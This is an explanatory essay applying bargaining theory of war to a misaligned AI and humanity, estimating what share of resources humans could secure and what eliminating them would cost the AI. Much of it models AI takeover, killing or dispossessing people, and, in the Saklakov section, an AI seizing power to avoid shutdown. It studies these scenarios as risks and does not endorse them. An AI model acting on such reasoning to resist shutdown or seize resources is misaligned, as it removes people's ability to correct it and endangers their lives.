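# How large a share of resources could humanity bargain for from a misaligned AI?

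## What would humans and an AI be bargaining over?

A misaligned AI has goals that conflict with those of humans. Most AI safety research is about how to avoid building such a system or how to keep one under control. A smaller body of work is about what happens once a misaligned AI exists, can act strategically on its goals, and is strong enough to threaten humanity. People who write about that situation use ideas from economics and the study of war. Rival states settle more often than they fight, largely because fighting destroys things that both sides want. If an AI and humanity settled for the same reason, they would divide land, energy, materials and computing power between them. Humanity's share would depend mainly on what the AI would lose by fighting.

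Suppose an AI wants things that humans also need. This could happen without any ill will, since a system with almost any large ambition has a use for farmland and electricity. Suppose it could eliminate humanity, but would lose time, equipment and whatever else humans destroyed before they were defeated. Suppose also that it is rational and self-interested in the economist's sense, meaning that it does whatever best serves its own goals and gives human welfare no weight. Humans would rather concede a great deal than die. Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, compare this situation to that of nations with incompatible goals, whose rivalry can end in catastrophic violence.

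*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models relations between humans and AI as a bargaining game, but doesn't require them to negotiate explicitly. Humans affect the AI through what they supply, such as labour and chips, and through the losses they can impose on it. The AI affects humans through what it produces and the resources it consumes. What each side gets depends on its "disagreement point", the outcome it faces if cooperation breaks down.

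### Fallback, ceiling and floor

Suppose a landlord wants a tenant out of a flat. The landlord would certainly win in court, and the tenant would leave with nothing, but the lawyers and months of unpaid rent would cost the landlord $5,000. If the tenant offers to leave for $3,000, the landlord saves $2,000 by agreeing. If the tenant asks for $5,001, the landlord does better in court. But if the deposit and first month's rent on another flat come to $8,000, the tenant will have nowhere to live even after bargaining perfectly and getting the full $5,000.

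A party's fallback is what it gets if there is no deal. Without one, the landlord has an empty flat and a $5,000 bill, and the tenant is homeless. Negotiation textbooks call a party's best fallback option its BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". The ceiling is the most the weaker party can get before the stronger one prefers to fight, here $5,000. The floor is the least the weaker party can get by on, here $8,000. The bargaining range is the set of deals that both sides prefer to a fight, here payments between zero and $5,000.

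If there is no deal, the AI's fallback is everything it could hold after a war, minus the resources it would lose by fighting. The human fallback is extinction. If the AI is sure to win, humans can ask for at most the resources it would lose by eliminating them. If there is a real chance that the AI would be defeated, they can ask for more, and the bargaining theory of war gives a formula for how much more.

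The ceiling is a maximum, and humans might get much less. A landlord who knows how weak the tenant's position is can offer $50, and the tenant is better off taking it. The floor depends on people's bodies, their numbers and their way of life. A higher floor doesn't raise the ceiling, since a self-interested AI has no reason to offer more when people need more. There are two floors, one for bare survival and one for present living standards, so a settlement could let people survive but leave them worse off than they are now. It could also keep only a small part of humanity alive.

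### The case for a settlement, and some doubts

Matthew Barnett works at Mechanize, a startup that builds training environments for AI models, and he favours faster AI development. In several online debates he has argued that rational AIs would rather compromise with humans than fight them. He relies on the view, common among social scientists, that war is usually costlier and riskier than trade for parties that are rational, well informed and able to negotiate. Some division of resources should therefore leave both sides better off than a war would. The argument does not require shared values, just as a cook and a diner can each get what they want from a restaurant meal without wanting the same things. Economists routinely model strangers, firms and countries as caring nothing for one another, and war is rarely the normal outcome in those models.

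Barnett supports the point with two thought experiments. In the first, genetically engineered humans become far cleverer than everyone else and eventually form a separate species. In the second, human minds copied onto computers build a civilisation vastly stronger than the biological one. Most people he asks expect trade and compromise in both cases, but war with AIs. They usually explain the difference by saying that engineered humans and copied minds would share human values. Barnett replies that the economics of war never depended on shared values.

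Barnett also doubts that a takeover, in which one or more AIs seize effectively all power without human consent, would be worthwhile for AIs. A plot may leak, and each extra ally makes a leak more likely. If the plot fails, the plotters may die or be punished. An AI that could own property and sell its labour could instead buy what it wanted, and a more skilled AI would earn more. Humans would live off their capital and existing legal privileges. He suggests that AIs would have a selfish reason to respect these, because every generation of AI will one day be obsolete and would not want a custom of taking wealth from those who are obsolete.

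One critic objected that a single AI's theft would hardly affect the custom, so each AI would have reason to steal before the others did. Barnett replied that laws would deal with lone thieves, whereas expropriating a whole group is a collective decision. This answers the critic's objection, but AIs deciding collectively could make it their custom to dispossess only humans, which would not threaten any AI, including older ones.

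Barnett does not think a settlement is guaranteed. He puts the chance that a misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at around 5%, if transformative AI (AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution) arrives this century.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, is less reassured by the same research. The simplest model of war predicts that rational parties will settle, but wars still happen, and economists have not agreed on what the model leaves out. Many of the proposed additions predict war, so Dai thinks war may in some sense be the default. One such addition is disagreement about the odds of winning. If the AI believes it has a 99% chance of winning and humans believe they have a 50% chance, humans will demand far more than the AI will grant.

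Barnett replied that humans already misjudge one another, yet most of them live in peace at any given time. He saw no reason why replacing one irrational party with a rational one should make war more likely. Dai answered that people have plenty of evidence about wars between humans but none about wars with AIs, so their beliefs about their chances against an AI could be wildly wrong. Dai seems right about human beliefs, though an AI that could safely demonstrate its strength would have a reason to do so.

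The two also disagreed about empathy. Dai thinks that empathy among humans reduces the number of wars, which would be a concern if AIs lacked it. Barnett pointed to 1500, when people presumably felt as much empathy as they do now but fought more. Greater wealth, more trade and an older population could explain the change since then. But Dai's claim was that both periods would have been bloodier without empathy, and comparing 1500 with today cannot test that.

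Dai's more serious worry is that a deal might not last. Humans who consume much and produce little would be an easy target, as landlords were after communist takeovers, and an AI that kept growing stronger could later take the resources humans had kept.

### From whether to how much

Charles Dillon, a quantitative trader and former volunteer forecaster at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, accepted for the sake of discussion that negotiation might suit both sides best, and asked what humans would get out of it. His post, *On negotiated settlements vs conflict with misaligned AGI*, appeared on Substack and on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any mental work a human can.

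His earlier *On Comparative Advantage & AGI* made a parallel point about wages. Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties produce more in total if each concentrates on what it does relatively best, even when one of them is better at everything. The principle determines who should do which task but not what anyone will earn, and a worker's pay can fall below the price of food. Similarly, a settlement can be better than war for both sides and still leave one of them with next to nothing.

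Barnett stresses that the economic models predict peace even between very unequal parties. If he is right, the inequality would instead show up in the terms of the peace, since an AI that could win a war with few losses has little reason to concede much to avoid one. Dillon concluded that the bargains on offer would probably leave humanity worse off than it is now. If so, the likelihood of a settlement is a poor reason to speed up AI development when doing so raises the risk of misalignment. He set aside deals in which only a small fraction of humanity survives and later flourishes, which he considered better than extinction but hardly a reason to hurry.

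Dillon also noted that humans could do even worse if an AI could credibly threaten something worse than extinction, because they might then accept terms they would otherwise refuse. He thought this unlikely, because carrying out the threat would use resources that the AI wants for other things.

### A share of what?

Any estimate of humanity's share has to specify the total, or resource base, being divided. Three totals recur in these debates. The smallest is today's Earth, with its land, raw materials, energy supply and industry. The next is the Sun's energy output, which an AI could in principle capture with a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of solar collectors around the star. The largest is the reachable universe, which includes all the matter and energy that an AI's spacecraft could get to before the expansion of space carried it out of range.

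The possible pools of resources differ enormously in size. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, says that about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or one part in 2.2 billion, falls on Earth. The Sun is one of a hundred billion or more stars in the Milky Way, itself one of billions of galaxies within reach. Barnett has used a share of 0.01% to suggest that a small fraction might still leave humans well off. That share of today's Earth would be tiny, but the same share of the Sun's output would be some 220,000 times the sunlight that reaches the planet.

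The fraction of resources that fighting would destroy or use up depends on the resource base in the same way. A war that ruined half the world's factories would consume a large part of Earth's current resources but almost none of the Sun's output. A ceiling calculated on one base therefore can't be compared with a floor calculated on another until both are in common units.

The relevant base depends on what the AI wants. An AI that wants only to run the present economy would count only Earth. One that wants as much matter and energy as possible would count the reachable universe, but it would have to start with Earth's materials while distant galaxies move out of reach. Dillon therefore argues that human-held resources would matter most to such an AI at the beginning. Humans would also have no other source of resources at that point. A concession that is tiny compared with the whole universe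 could still be a significant loss to an AI trying to expand quickly.

### Which AIs, and how strong?

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* describes three ways a partnership between humans and far more capable AI might last: the AI might still need humans, stay subordinate to them, or care about them. A subordinate AI cannot eliminate anyone, and one that cares enough about people will not want to. The AI in this scenario is neither subordinate nor caring enough, so humans can bargain only with what they supply and what they can damage.

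The AI must also be able to gain from a deal. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Salib argues that an AI driven to pursue its own goals would have to seize power if the law treats AIs as property, because it could not negotiate peacefully for anything. He proposes letting AIs own property and make contracts, as corporations do. A settlement requires some arrangement like this, backed by law or force, that lets the AI keep what it is granted.

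"The AI" can mean one system or many. Dillon treats a group of AIs that coordinate against humanity as much the same as a single AI, and he includes cases where humans have AI allies but are still heavily outmatched. Barnett expects that a real war would not simply pit humans against AIs. If he is right, humans might benefit from rivalry among the AIs, and a united bloc would be the harder opponent. Treating humanity as a single rational bargainer is generous to humanity, because governments and publics often act against their joint interest, especially when they start wars.

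The AI's strength could range from roughly human level to overwhelming superiority. An AI near the bottom of that range might lose a war, and humans might shut it down even without one. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, studies when a self-interested AI facing possible shutdown would do better to seize power than to keep cooperating. He models the choice as a Markov decision process, in which an agent acts step by step and each action affects both its immediate reward and the situation it faces next. An AI at the top of the range would almost surely win a war, so its fallback if bargaining fails is nearly the whole resource base, minus what is lost in the war.

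## What shares does bargaining theory allow?

In the bargaining theory of war, each side compares settling with fighting, as the landlord compared settling with going to court. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) treated war as a costly lottery, in which each side has some chance of taking everything in dispute and both lose something by fighting. He wanted to explain why states fight when a settlement would spare them those losses. The same model shows how much each side could get from a settlement.

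### The bargaining range

Let the resource base equal 1. Let p be the AI's chance of winning a war, and d the fraction of the resource base that the war would destroy or use up. The winner gets the remaining 1 − d, and the loser gets nothing. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) uses this version of the bargaining model for two states in a territorial dispute, and Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies it to AI and humanity.

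On average, the AI can expect p(1 − d) from a war, and humans can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). Neither side will settle for less than it expects from fighting. Since the AI must get at least p(1 − d), humans can get at most whatever is left. The human share therefore lies between

(1 − p)(1 − d) and 1 − p(1 − d).

The gap between these limits is d. The two sides' expectations from war add up to only 1 − d, while a peaceful settlement gives them the full 1 to divide, so a settlement always has d to spare. Any war that destroys something leaves room for a deal, however likely the AI is to win. (Goldstein's text gives the limits as p(1 − d) and (1 − p)(1 − d), which is a slip. Those are the two sides' payoffs from war, and for equally strong sides they are the same number, which would leave no range at all.)

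Suppose the AI and humanity each have a 50% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of everything. Each side expects to get 40% by fighting, so a settlement both prefer to war gives humans between 40% and 60%. If the AI has a 90% chance of winning and the war would destroy 10%, the human share is between 9% and 19%. With a 99% chance and 1% destroyed, it is between about 1% and 2%. If the AI is certain to win, the human share is between zero and whatever share the war would destroy.

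The upper limit on humanity's share, 1 − p(1 − d), can also be written as (1 − p) + pd, which separates the two sources of humanity's bargaining power. The first term is the chance that the AI loses. The second is the chance that it wins multiplied by the share of resources destroyed. In the example where the AI has a 99% chance of victory and 1% of resources are destroyed, each term contributes about one percentage point. A 1% chance of defeating the AI is therefore worth about as much to humans as the ability to destroy 1% of the resources.

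If the AI is certain to win, the first term is zero, and the most humans can get is the share of resources the AI would lose in a conflict. For example, if the AI would lose a thousandth of the resource base by eliminating humans, humans can get at most a thousandth.

A side's threat to fight is believable only if war would give it more than it already has. Powell calls a state in that position "dissatisfied". In the evenly matched example, an AI that already held 45% of all resources would have no reason to start a war that gave it 40% on average. An AI that held almost nothing would be dissatisfied even with poor odds. If it had a 10% chance of victory and war destroyed 20% of all resources, it could expect 8% from fighting, and humans would have to offer it about that much to avoid war.

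### Who bears the costs

Fearon's version of the model counts each side's costs separately. In his example, two people have $100 to divide. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100. Fighting is worth $30 to each person, an expected $50 minus the $20 cost, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. Powell's formula gives the same limits if d is 40%, because the fight uses up $40 of the $100.

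Let c be the AI's own cost of fighting, as a fraction of the resource base. War is then worth p − c to the AI, and the ceiling on the human share is 1 − p + c. When the AI is certain to win, the ceiling is c. Losses that fall only on humans reduce the least that humans would accept but do not increase the most they could get. For example, a war that would destroy every hospital on Earth gives humans no extra bargaining power if the AI has no use for hospitals. This version seems to fit an AI better than Powell's, in which every loss reduces what the winner gets. Two states that fight over a province usually both want its towns intact, but an AI may want only the land and the power stations.

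Fearon also points out that the model measures the costs of war relative to what a side stands to gain. A state that cares little about the disputed territory will decide that even a small war is not worth fighting. An AI with modest needs might likewise leave humans a large share because taking it would not be worth the trouble, while an AI with a use for every spare tonne of metal would put up with a far more damaging war.

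Both versions assume that keeping the peace uses no resources. Powell notes that many models of war leave out the cost of maintaining armed forces, and that a state may prefer to fight if guarding against an enemy forever would cost more than trying to get rid of it. An AI that left humans alive might have to guard against sabotage, or against humans building a rival AI. If guarding uses a fraction g of the resource base, the ceiling falls to 1 − p(1 − d) − g. When victory is certain, a war would consume 1% of the resource base and permanent guarding would consume 2%, the AI has no reason to offer humans anything. Weapons that could hurt the AI therefore raise the ceiling by increasing the losses from war, but they may also lower it by making more guarding necessary.

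### What the model assumes

Fearon's result assumes, among other things, that there is one true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Wei Dai's example of a confident AI and overconfident humans shows how differing estimates can leave no split that both sides would accept.

He also assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake. A side that dislikes gambling will accept less than its average payoff from a war to avoid the risk of losing, and humans facing extinction would presumably accept much less. This lowers the bottom of the range but not the top, which depends on what the AI would accept. The AI would concede more than the formula allows only if it disliked gambling too.

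Finally, Fearon assumes that the disputed resources can be split into shares of any size. Land, electricity and computing power are easy to split, but control of a single missile-defence system is not. Fearon thinks such cases rarely rule out a bargain, since the side that gives something up can get something else in return. Powell argues that a bargain exists even without such compensation. The two sides could draw lots with the same odds as the war, and the winner would take the resources undamaged. If the AI had a 90% chance of winning a war that would destroy 10% of the resources, the lottery would give humans a 10% chance of getting everything, rather than a 10% chance of getting what the war left. But the loser must then honour the result, and people who had just lost a lottery for their own survival would have strong reason to fight anyway.

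### Where in the range would a deal fall?

The range from zero to d includes deals that give humans nothing. To predict a specific share, a theory needs assumptions about how the two sides negotiate.

In the simplest negotiation, one side makes a single offer and the other either accepts it or fights. Powell shows that the side making the offer gives the other exactly what war would be worth to it and keeps the rest. It therefore gains d compared with war, which is the entire saving from peace. Humans get the ceiling if they make the offer. If the AI makes it, they get (1 − p)(1 − d), which is zero when the AI is certain to win.

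This advantage belongs to whoever makes the final offer. *ECO2030* (Osborne 2018), the slides for a microeconomics course at the University of Toronto, describes a game in which the side that receives the first offer can refuse it and make one counteroffer, after which talks end. If neither side loses anything by waiting, the side that makes the counteroffer gets everything. To benefit from a final offer, a party therefore has to convince the other that it is final. An AI might be able to do this by showing humans that it had programmed its weapons to fire after one refusal. A human government that promised never to negotiate again would be harder to believe, since governments often change their minds.

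The mathematician John Nash proposed a more even-handed solution. *Bargaining and markets* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1990) traces the formal theory of bargaining to his work in the early 1950s. Nash's solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. If each side values every unit of resources equally, the product is largest when their gains are equal. Each side then gets its expected payoff from war plus half the resources that war would have destroyed, so the human share is (1 − p)(1 − d) + d/2.

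| AI's chance of winning | Fraction war destroys | Human share if the AI makes the only offer | Human share if they split the saving equally | Human share if humans make the only offer (the ceiling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% | 14% | 19% |
| 99% | 1% | 1% | 1.5% | 2% |
| 100% | 10% | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| 100% | 1% | 0% | 0.5% | 1% |

The difference between the columns matters most when the AI is very strong. Humans get at least 40% however the talks go if the two sides are equally strong, but if the AI is certain to win, how the talks go determines whether humans get anything.

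Ordinary haggling can also lead to an equal split. Osborne describes a negotiation in which the sides take turns making offers, and each refusal carries a small risk that talks collapse by accident. A false alarm in a military crisis could similarly start a war that neither side chose. As the risk per refusal approaches zero, the deal approaches an equal split of the saving. If every refusal led to war, whoever made the first offer would take the whole saving, because the other side could only accept or fight.

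### Patience

In 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein published a bargaining model in which talks never collapse, but both sides lose from delay because they would rather have resources now than later. A side's discount factor measures how much it values resources received next round relative to the same resources now. Suppose the AI's discount factor is 0.99 and humanity's is 0.9, so that waiting one round reduces the value of the AI's share by 1% and humanity's by 10%. Suppose also that they are dividing the resources saved by avoiding war.

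Each side offers the other just enough that it would gain nothing by waiting. Let H be the fraction of the saving that humans keep when they make the offer, and A the fraction the AI keeps when it makes the offer. If the AI refuses a human offer, it can get A one round later, which is worth 0.99A to it now. Humans must therefore offer it that much, so 1 − H = 0.99A. By the same reasoning, 1 − A = 0.9H. Solving these equations gives H = 0.01/0.109, or about 9.2%.

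Humans therefore get about 9% of the saving if they make the first offer and about 8% if the AI does. If the AI is sure to win and a war would destroy 10% of all resources, 9% of the saving is less than 1% of all resources. An equal split of the saving would have given humans 5%.

If the two discount factors were swapped, making the AI the impatient one, humans would get about 92% of the saving by going first. An AI that doesn't age might be willing to wait for centuries, whereas people have to eat and politicians have to win elections. But an AI in a hurry to reach distant galaxies would be less patient. How fast the AI thinks has little effect on the split. If offers take a second instead of a month, both sides lose less by waiting for the next one, but humans are still about ten times as impatient as the AI, so they still get roughly a tenth of the saving.

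### Fighting as an outside option

In Nash's solution, a party with a better fallback always gets a better deal. Bargaining economists have found that this isn't always reasonable. Suppose a worker and an employer have $100 to divide and would normally settle on $50 each. If another firm offers the worker $30, nothing changes, because the worker wouldn't give up $50 for $30. If the other firm offers $60, the first employer has to match it, but doesn't have to pay more, because the worker can't get more than $60 by leaving.

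This is the outside option principle. A party's outside option, such as the other job, changes the deal only if it is worth more than the party would have got without it, and then the party gets exactly what the option is worth. Suppose that an AI is certain to win a war against humans, but the war would destroy 10% of everything. Suppose also that neither side can use the disputed resources until they agree, and that both are equally patient. If war were impossible, they would split the resources about equally. War would give the AI 90%, so humans have to offer it 90%, but no more, because the AI can't get more by fighting. Humans keep the 10% that avoiding war saves, which is twice what Nash's solution gives them.

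The principle has some experimental support. *An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) found that it predicted people's deals better than the older method of putting outside options into Nash's formula as fallbacks. In *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Murnighan, 1993), however, the data largely contradicted the predictions of game theory, and players often wasted part of what they could have shared. Players with no outside option demanded more than the theory predicted. This is a little worrying because humans negotiating with a powerful AI would have at best a very poor outside option, although people may behave differently when their lives are at stake.

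The principle also holds only under certain conditions, including limits on when a party can walk out, and a powerful AI might not meet them. In Osborne's version, the party with the outside option can take it only after hearing the other side's offer. If that party can also walk out as soon as the other side refuses its own offer, several outcomes become possible. *Opting Out* (Sloof 2005) compared the two arrangements in an experiment. Theory predicts that the first party to make an offer gets much more when it can walk out after a refusal, because the other side can no longer gain by threatening to drag out the talks. The results broadly matched this prediction. An AI strong enough to eliminate humanity could presumably attack at any time, including right after humans refused its offer.

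The principle also assumes that war begins only if someone chooses it. If war might break out by accident during the talks, Osborne's other model applies, and the AI gets more whenever its prospects in war improve. The result then moves back towards an equal split of the saving.

The split also depends on what happens during a deadlock. In the example with 10% destroyed, both sides were equally patient and neither could use the disputed resources until they agreed. If the AI were far more patient, with the discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9 used earlier, it would get about 91% of the whole resource base through patience alone. Humans would then get about 9% even if the AI would lose 20% of the resources by going to war, because it would not need to threaten war. An AI that could quietly use the disputed resources during talks would get even more.

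The value of the outside option must also be fixed in advance. The average payoff from a war is roughly fixed, but an AI might have other options, such as a deal with a different group of humans. *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* (Abreu and Manea, 2025) studies a seller who can bargain with either of two buyers. Suppose one buyer values the item at $10 and the other at $8. The principle predicts that the seller will get $8 from the first buyer, because the second would pay up to $8. But when all three are very patient, any price from $5 to $10 is possible, depending on how each expects the others to react when an offer fails. An AI that could settle with either of two rival governments would be in the seller's position. Osborne notes that when three or more parties must all approve a deal, any division at all can be the outcome.

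The ceiling is therefore a poor guess at what humans would get from a very strong AI. Humans would reach it only by making the final offer or relying on the outside option principle. An AI that could attack at any time, wait longer than humans and make believable final offers would keep most of the saving.

### Shares too small to live on

So far we have assumed that each extra percentage point is worth the same to humans as the one before. This can't hold near the floor, where a share slightly too small to keep people alive is worth little more than no share.

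Suppose again that the AI has a 90% chance of winning a war that would destroy 10% of the resources, so that humans could get up to 19% in a deal. If humanity needs 30% to survive, no deal that the AI would accept gives humans enough, and they would do better to take their 10% chance of winning the war. The two sides would then fight even though the formula gives a range of deals.

Powell's idea of drawing lots could in principle prevent this war. The AI could agree to a lottery that gave humans a 60% chance of getting 30% of everything, and nothing otherwise. The AI would give up 18% on average, which is less than the 19% it would be willing to concede, and humans would have a 60% chance of surviving instead of 10%. But if humans lost, they would have to accept the result without fighting, and it is hard to see why they would. Humanity could also shrink so that it needed less, but that would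 be a terrible way to make a deal work.

Needing a minimum share to survive might help humans bargain, if that floor is below the ceiling on what the AI would concede. Suppose the AI is certain to win a war but would lose 6% of resources fighting it, and humans need 5% to survive. An equal split of the 6% saved by avoiding war would give humans 3%. But humans who would starve on 3% lose nothing by refusing it, and the AI would rather concede 5% than lose 6%. The need for 5% makes refusing a smaller share believable, though it doesn't raise the ceiling.

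This works only if humans act together. If a population needs a 5% share to feed itself, 3% could feed three-fifths of it, and those who expected to be among the survivors would have a strong reason to accept that offer. An AI could make the offer more tempting by naming the countries it intended to spare.

People may also reject terms that would leave them enough to live on. Powell criticises simple bargaining models for implying that a state with full information always gives in to a stronger demand rather than fight, however much it has to give up. By August 1939 the British government had a fairly clear idea of what Hitler wanted. The foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating him if he really meant to annex land in the east, and Britain went to war soon afterwards. Powell explains that states cannot trust one another to keep their agreements. Models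 that count only resources also leave out the fact that many people would rather fight than live under certain rulers.

### When power is very unequal

Goldstein limits his argument to AIs with roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems would pose little danger. In his view, models of strategic conflict would be irrelevant to much stronger ones, just as they are to people stepping on anthills. As the difference in power grows, the stronger side's losses from conflict shrink towards zero.

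The formula still gives an answer in such cases. If the AI has a 99.99% chance of winning and a war would destroy 0.01% of the resource base, the ceiling is about 0.02%. But the AI may no longer have an interest in making a deal. Humans, unlike ants, can make an offer and understand a reply, so an AI that would lose anything by fighting could gain by settling. However, talking to eight billion people, drawing boundaries and checking that everyone respects them would also use resources. If the AI would lose more that way than by fighting, it would have no reason to negotiate.

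## What would eliminating humans cost the AI, and could humans raise the price?

If an AI is nearly certain to win a fight against humans, they can bargain for roughly what it would lose by fighting. Nobody knows how much that is, and it would change as the AI grew stronger. Some kinds of losses would shrink much faster than others.

Goldstein counts casualties, ruined infrastructure and spending on weapons among the costs of war. An AI that can copy itself might not mind casualties, but it would have to use computing power, machines and energy to try to eliminate humans. The attempt might fail, and the AI could then lose everything. The fighting could also wreck power stations and chip factories that the AI wanted to keep. The AI would lose time too, and a rival AI could attack it or claim resources first while it was busy with humans.

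The table adds up these costs for two imaginary AIs, using invented figures that are each a share of the resource base. The ceiling comes from Fearon's version of the model, in which it equals the AI's chance of losing plus its own costs.

| | AI that might well lose | Dominant AI without rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the attempt fails | 30% | 0.1% |
| Effort | 2% | 0.01% |
| Useful infrastructure destroyed | 10% | 0.1% |
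| Time lost | 3% | 0.01% |
| Losses to rival AIs | 5% | 0% |
| Ceiling on the human share | 50% | 0.22% |

As the AI grows stronger, eliminating humans takes less effort and is less likely to fail. Better planning lets the AI do the same job with fewer machines, and an AI with a thousand times as many machines can commit a much smaller fraction of them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* generalizes this by measuring the AI's losses as a share of everything it could produce. If humans can inflict a loss of 10 units and the AI's potential output grows from 100 units to 10,000, the loss falls from 10% of that output to 0.1%.

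That reasoning applies to losses of a fixed size, but if humans destroy a tenth of an AI's factories, it loses a tenth of its output however productive the factories are. This loss shrinks only if the AI guards its factories better, rebuilds them faster or spreads them over more places.

How much lost time matters to the AI depends more on what it wants than on how strong it is. A month of fighting would hardly matter to an AI that planned to use the Sun's energy for a billion years, but it could ruin one that was racing a competitor.

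An AI can grow far stronger than humanity and remain just as exposed to rivals, because another AI may be its equal. But rivalry doesn't reliably protect humans. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover, as he wrote in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An AI with no competitor gains almost nothing by expanding a couple of days faster, but an AI at war with an equal might gain a much larger share of everything, which would give it a strong reason to seize what humans hold.

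Dillon judged that the direct cost of eliminating humanity would be much lower than the value of the resources people need to live, even if they resisted strongly. He gave no calculation, but he assumed an AI that could defeat humans with high confidence, which removes the largest cost that the weaker AI in the table faces.

Christiano's figure for advanced AIs is far lower. He thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it below one in a billion by spending much less than a trillionth of its resources. Even if every serious inconvenience meant total defeat, humans could then bargain for at most about a billionth of its resources.

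### Why a weak AI would pay more

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the US policy research institute RAND, led a 2025 study of whether an AI could kill everyone. His team expected to find no scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are so numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. They concluded instead that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about but not impossible, he writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of key physical systems, persuade people to help it, hide what it was doing, and keep going without human support as society collapsed. The team thought the AI would fail unless it did all of these.

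These requirements are hard for a weak AI to meet. Anyone it recruits might report it, and the owners of any system it tries to control may notice. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit organisation, replied that the difficulty largely disappears once an AI has control, since it could then take as long as it liked. This is a fair objection to treating extinction as nearly impossible, but the AI would still have to gain control first, which is when it would face most of the danger.

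The difficulty of killing everyone matters less for bargaining than it seems to, because an AI that wants farmland and power stations could take them and leave scattered survivors on land it had no use for. Its alternative to a deal is whichever way of taking the resources comes with the smallest losses to itself, whether or not that way ends in extinction. The last few thousand people might be extremely hard to reach, but if they could no longer interfere, that difficulty wouldn't raise the maximum share humanity could bargain for.

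A weak AI also depends on people to keep it running. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed everyone in a world like today's would probably doom itself. It would need an electricity grid that people operate and repair. It would also need new chips, since specialised AI processors last about five to seven years. Only a few companies can carry out each stage of making them, and much of the knowledge is in the heads of experienced engineers.

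Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. In January 2026, she wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that AI might reach this point within five years and was more likely than not to do so within ten. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median guess was 50 years. He has watched delivery robots and self-driving cars spread far more slowly than their early success suggested, and he expects cheap, durable humanoid robots to take a long time too.

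Self-sufficiency would probably come in stages, some of which Cotra describes in a later post in Planned Obsolescence. At first, machines can only just keep an industry going without people, and output collapses if people leave. Eventually the industry produces more without people, because they only get in the way. Besides whatever the fighting destroyed, an AI that eliminated humanity would lose most of its production at the earlier stage and none at the later one.

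However, an AI's dependence on humans protects their lives better than their property. Cotra thinks AIs could take over the world and keep control while still relying on humans for some physical work. Such an AI would need to keep its engineers alive, but it could take their land and pay them very little.

A weak AI also has more reason to kill than a strong one, even though killing is harder for it. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control dangerous AIs, argues that a less powerful AI would be less sure of winning, or of staying in power, while large numbers of people were alive. Redwood also says an AI might spare people to keep human allies during the transition. Its rough guess is that a takeover itself would kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. These figures exclude cases where the AI's later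 industrial growth made humans extinct.

### Could the AI save resources by eliminating humans?

Soares argues that the AI could lose more by leaving humans alive than by eliminating them. People who had just built one superintelligence could build another, and the second might be strong enough to threaten the first. He thinks killing people would be easier than securing all of the AI's infrastructure against whatever they built next. If he is right, an AI that was certain to win a war against humans would have no reason to offer them anything, because guarding against them would take more resources than fighting them.

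Saklakov works out how much an AI would pay to be rid of a related danger, the risk that humans shut it down. His AI earns one unit of reward in every period that it operates. Let γ be its discount factor and s the chance that humans shut it down in a given period. Cooperating is worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − s)) to the AI. Taking over is worth γ/(1 − γ), minus the cost of the attack, because the AI gives up one period's reward to attack and is safe afterwards. The highest cost at which it would still attack is therefore

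γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − s)).

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per period, this is 99 − 50.25, or 48.75 units. The AI would give up nearly half the value of a secure future to escape a risk that sounds small. If the chance of shutdown were 0.1%, it would give up only about 8 units. With no chance of shutdown, the result would be −1, and the AI would not attack even if attacking required no resources.

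In the model, attacks always succeed, and the AI's only motive for attacking is its own safety, because the model leaves out anything the AI would gain by taking human property. When safety is the motive, humans improve their position by becoming less dangerous. If they could show that they would never shut the AI down or build a rival, the AI would gain less by removing them.

Without such a promise, the AI could watch people instead of killing them. Soares thinks this would be harder, since clever people would keep trying to get around the monitoring. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about advanced AI, disagreed in the comments, arguing that an AI civilisation could assign several superintelligent guards to every person without using much energy compared with human bodies. The guards would rely on the same AI and robots that the civilisation used everywhere else.

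Shulman's comparison can be roughly quantified. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so if guards used that much power for each of eight billion people, they would need 0.8 trillion watts. That is about two quadrillionths of the Sun's output, some 500 times less than Christiano's trillionth, but about 4% of the energy the world uses today. It would be negligible for an AI that had captured the Sun's energy, but noticeable for one that still depended on Earth's power stations.

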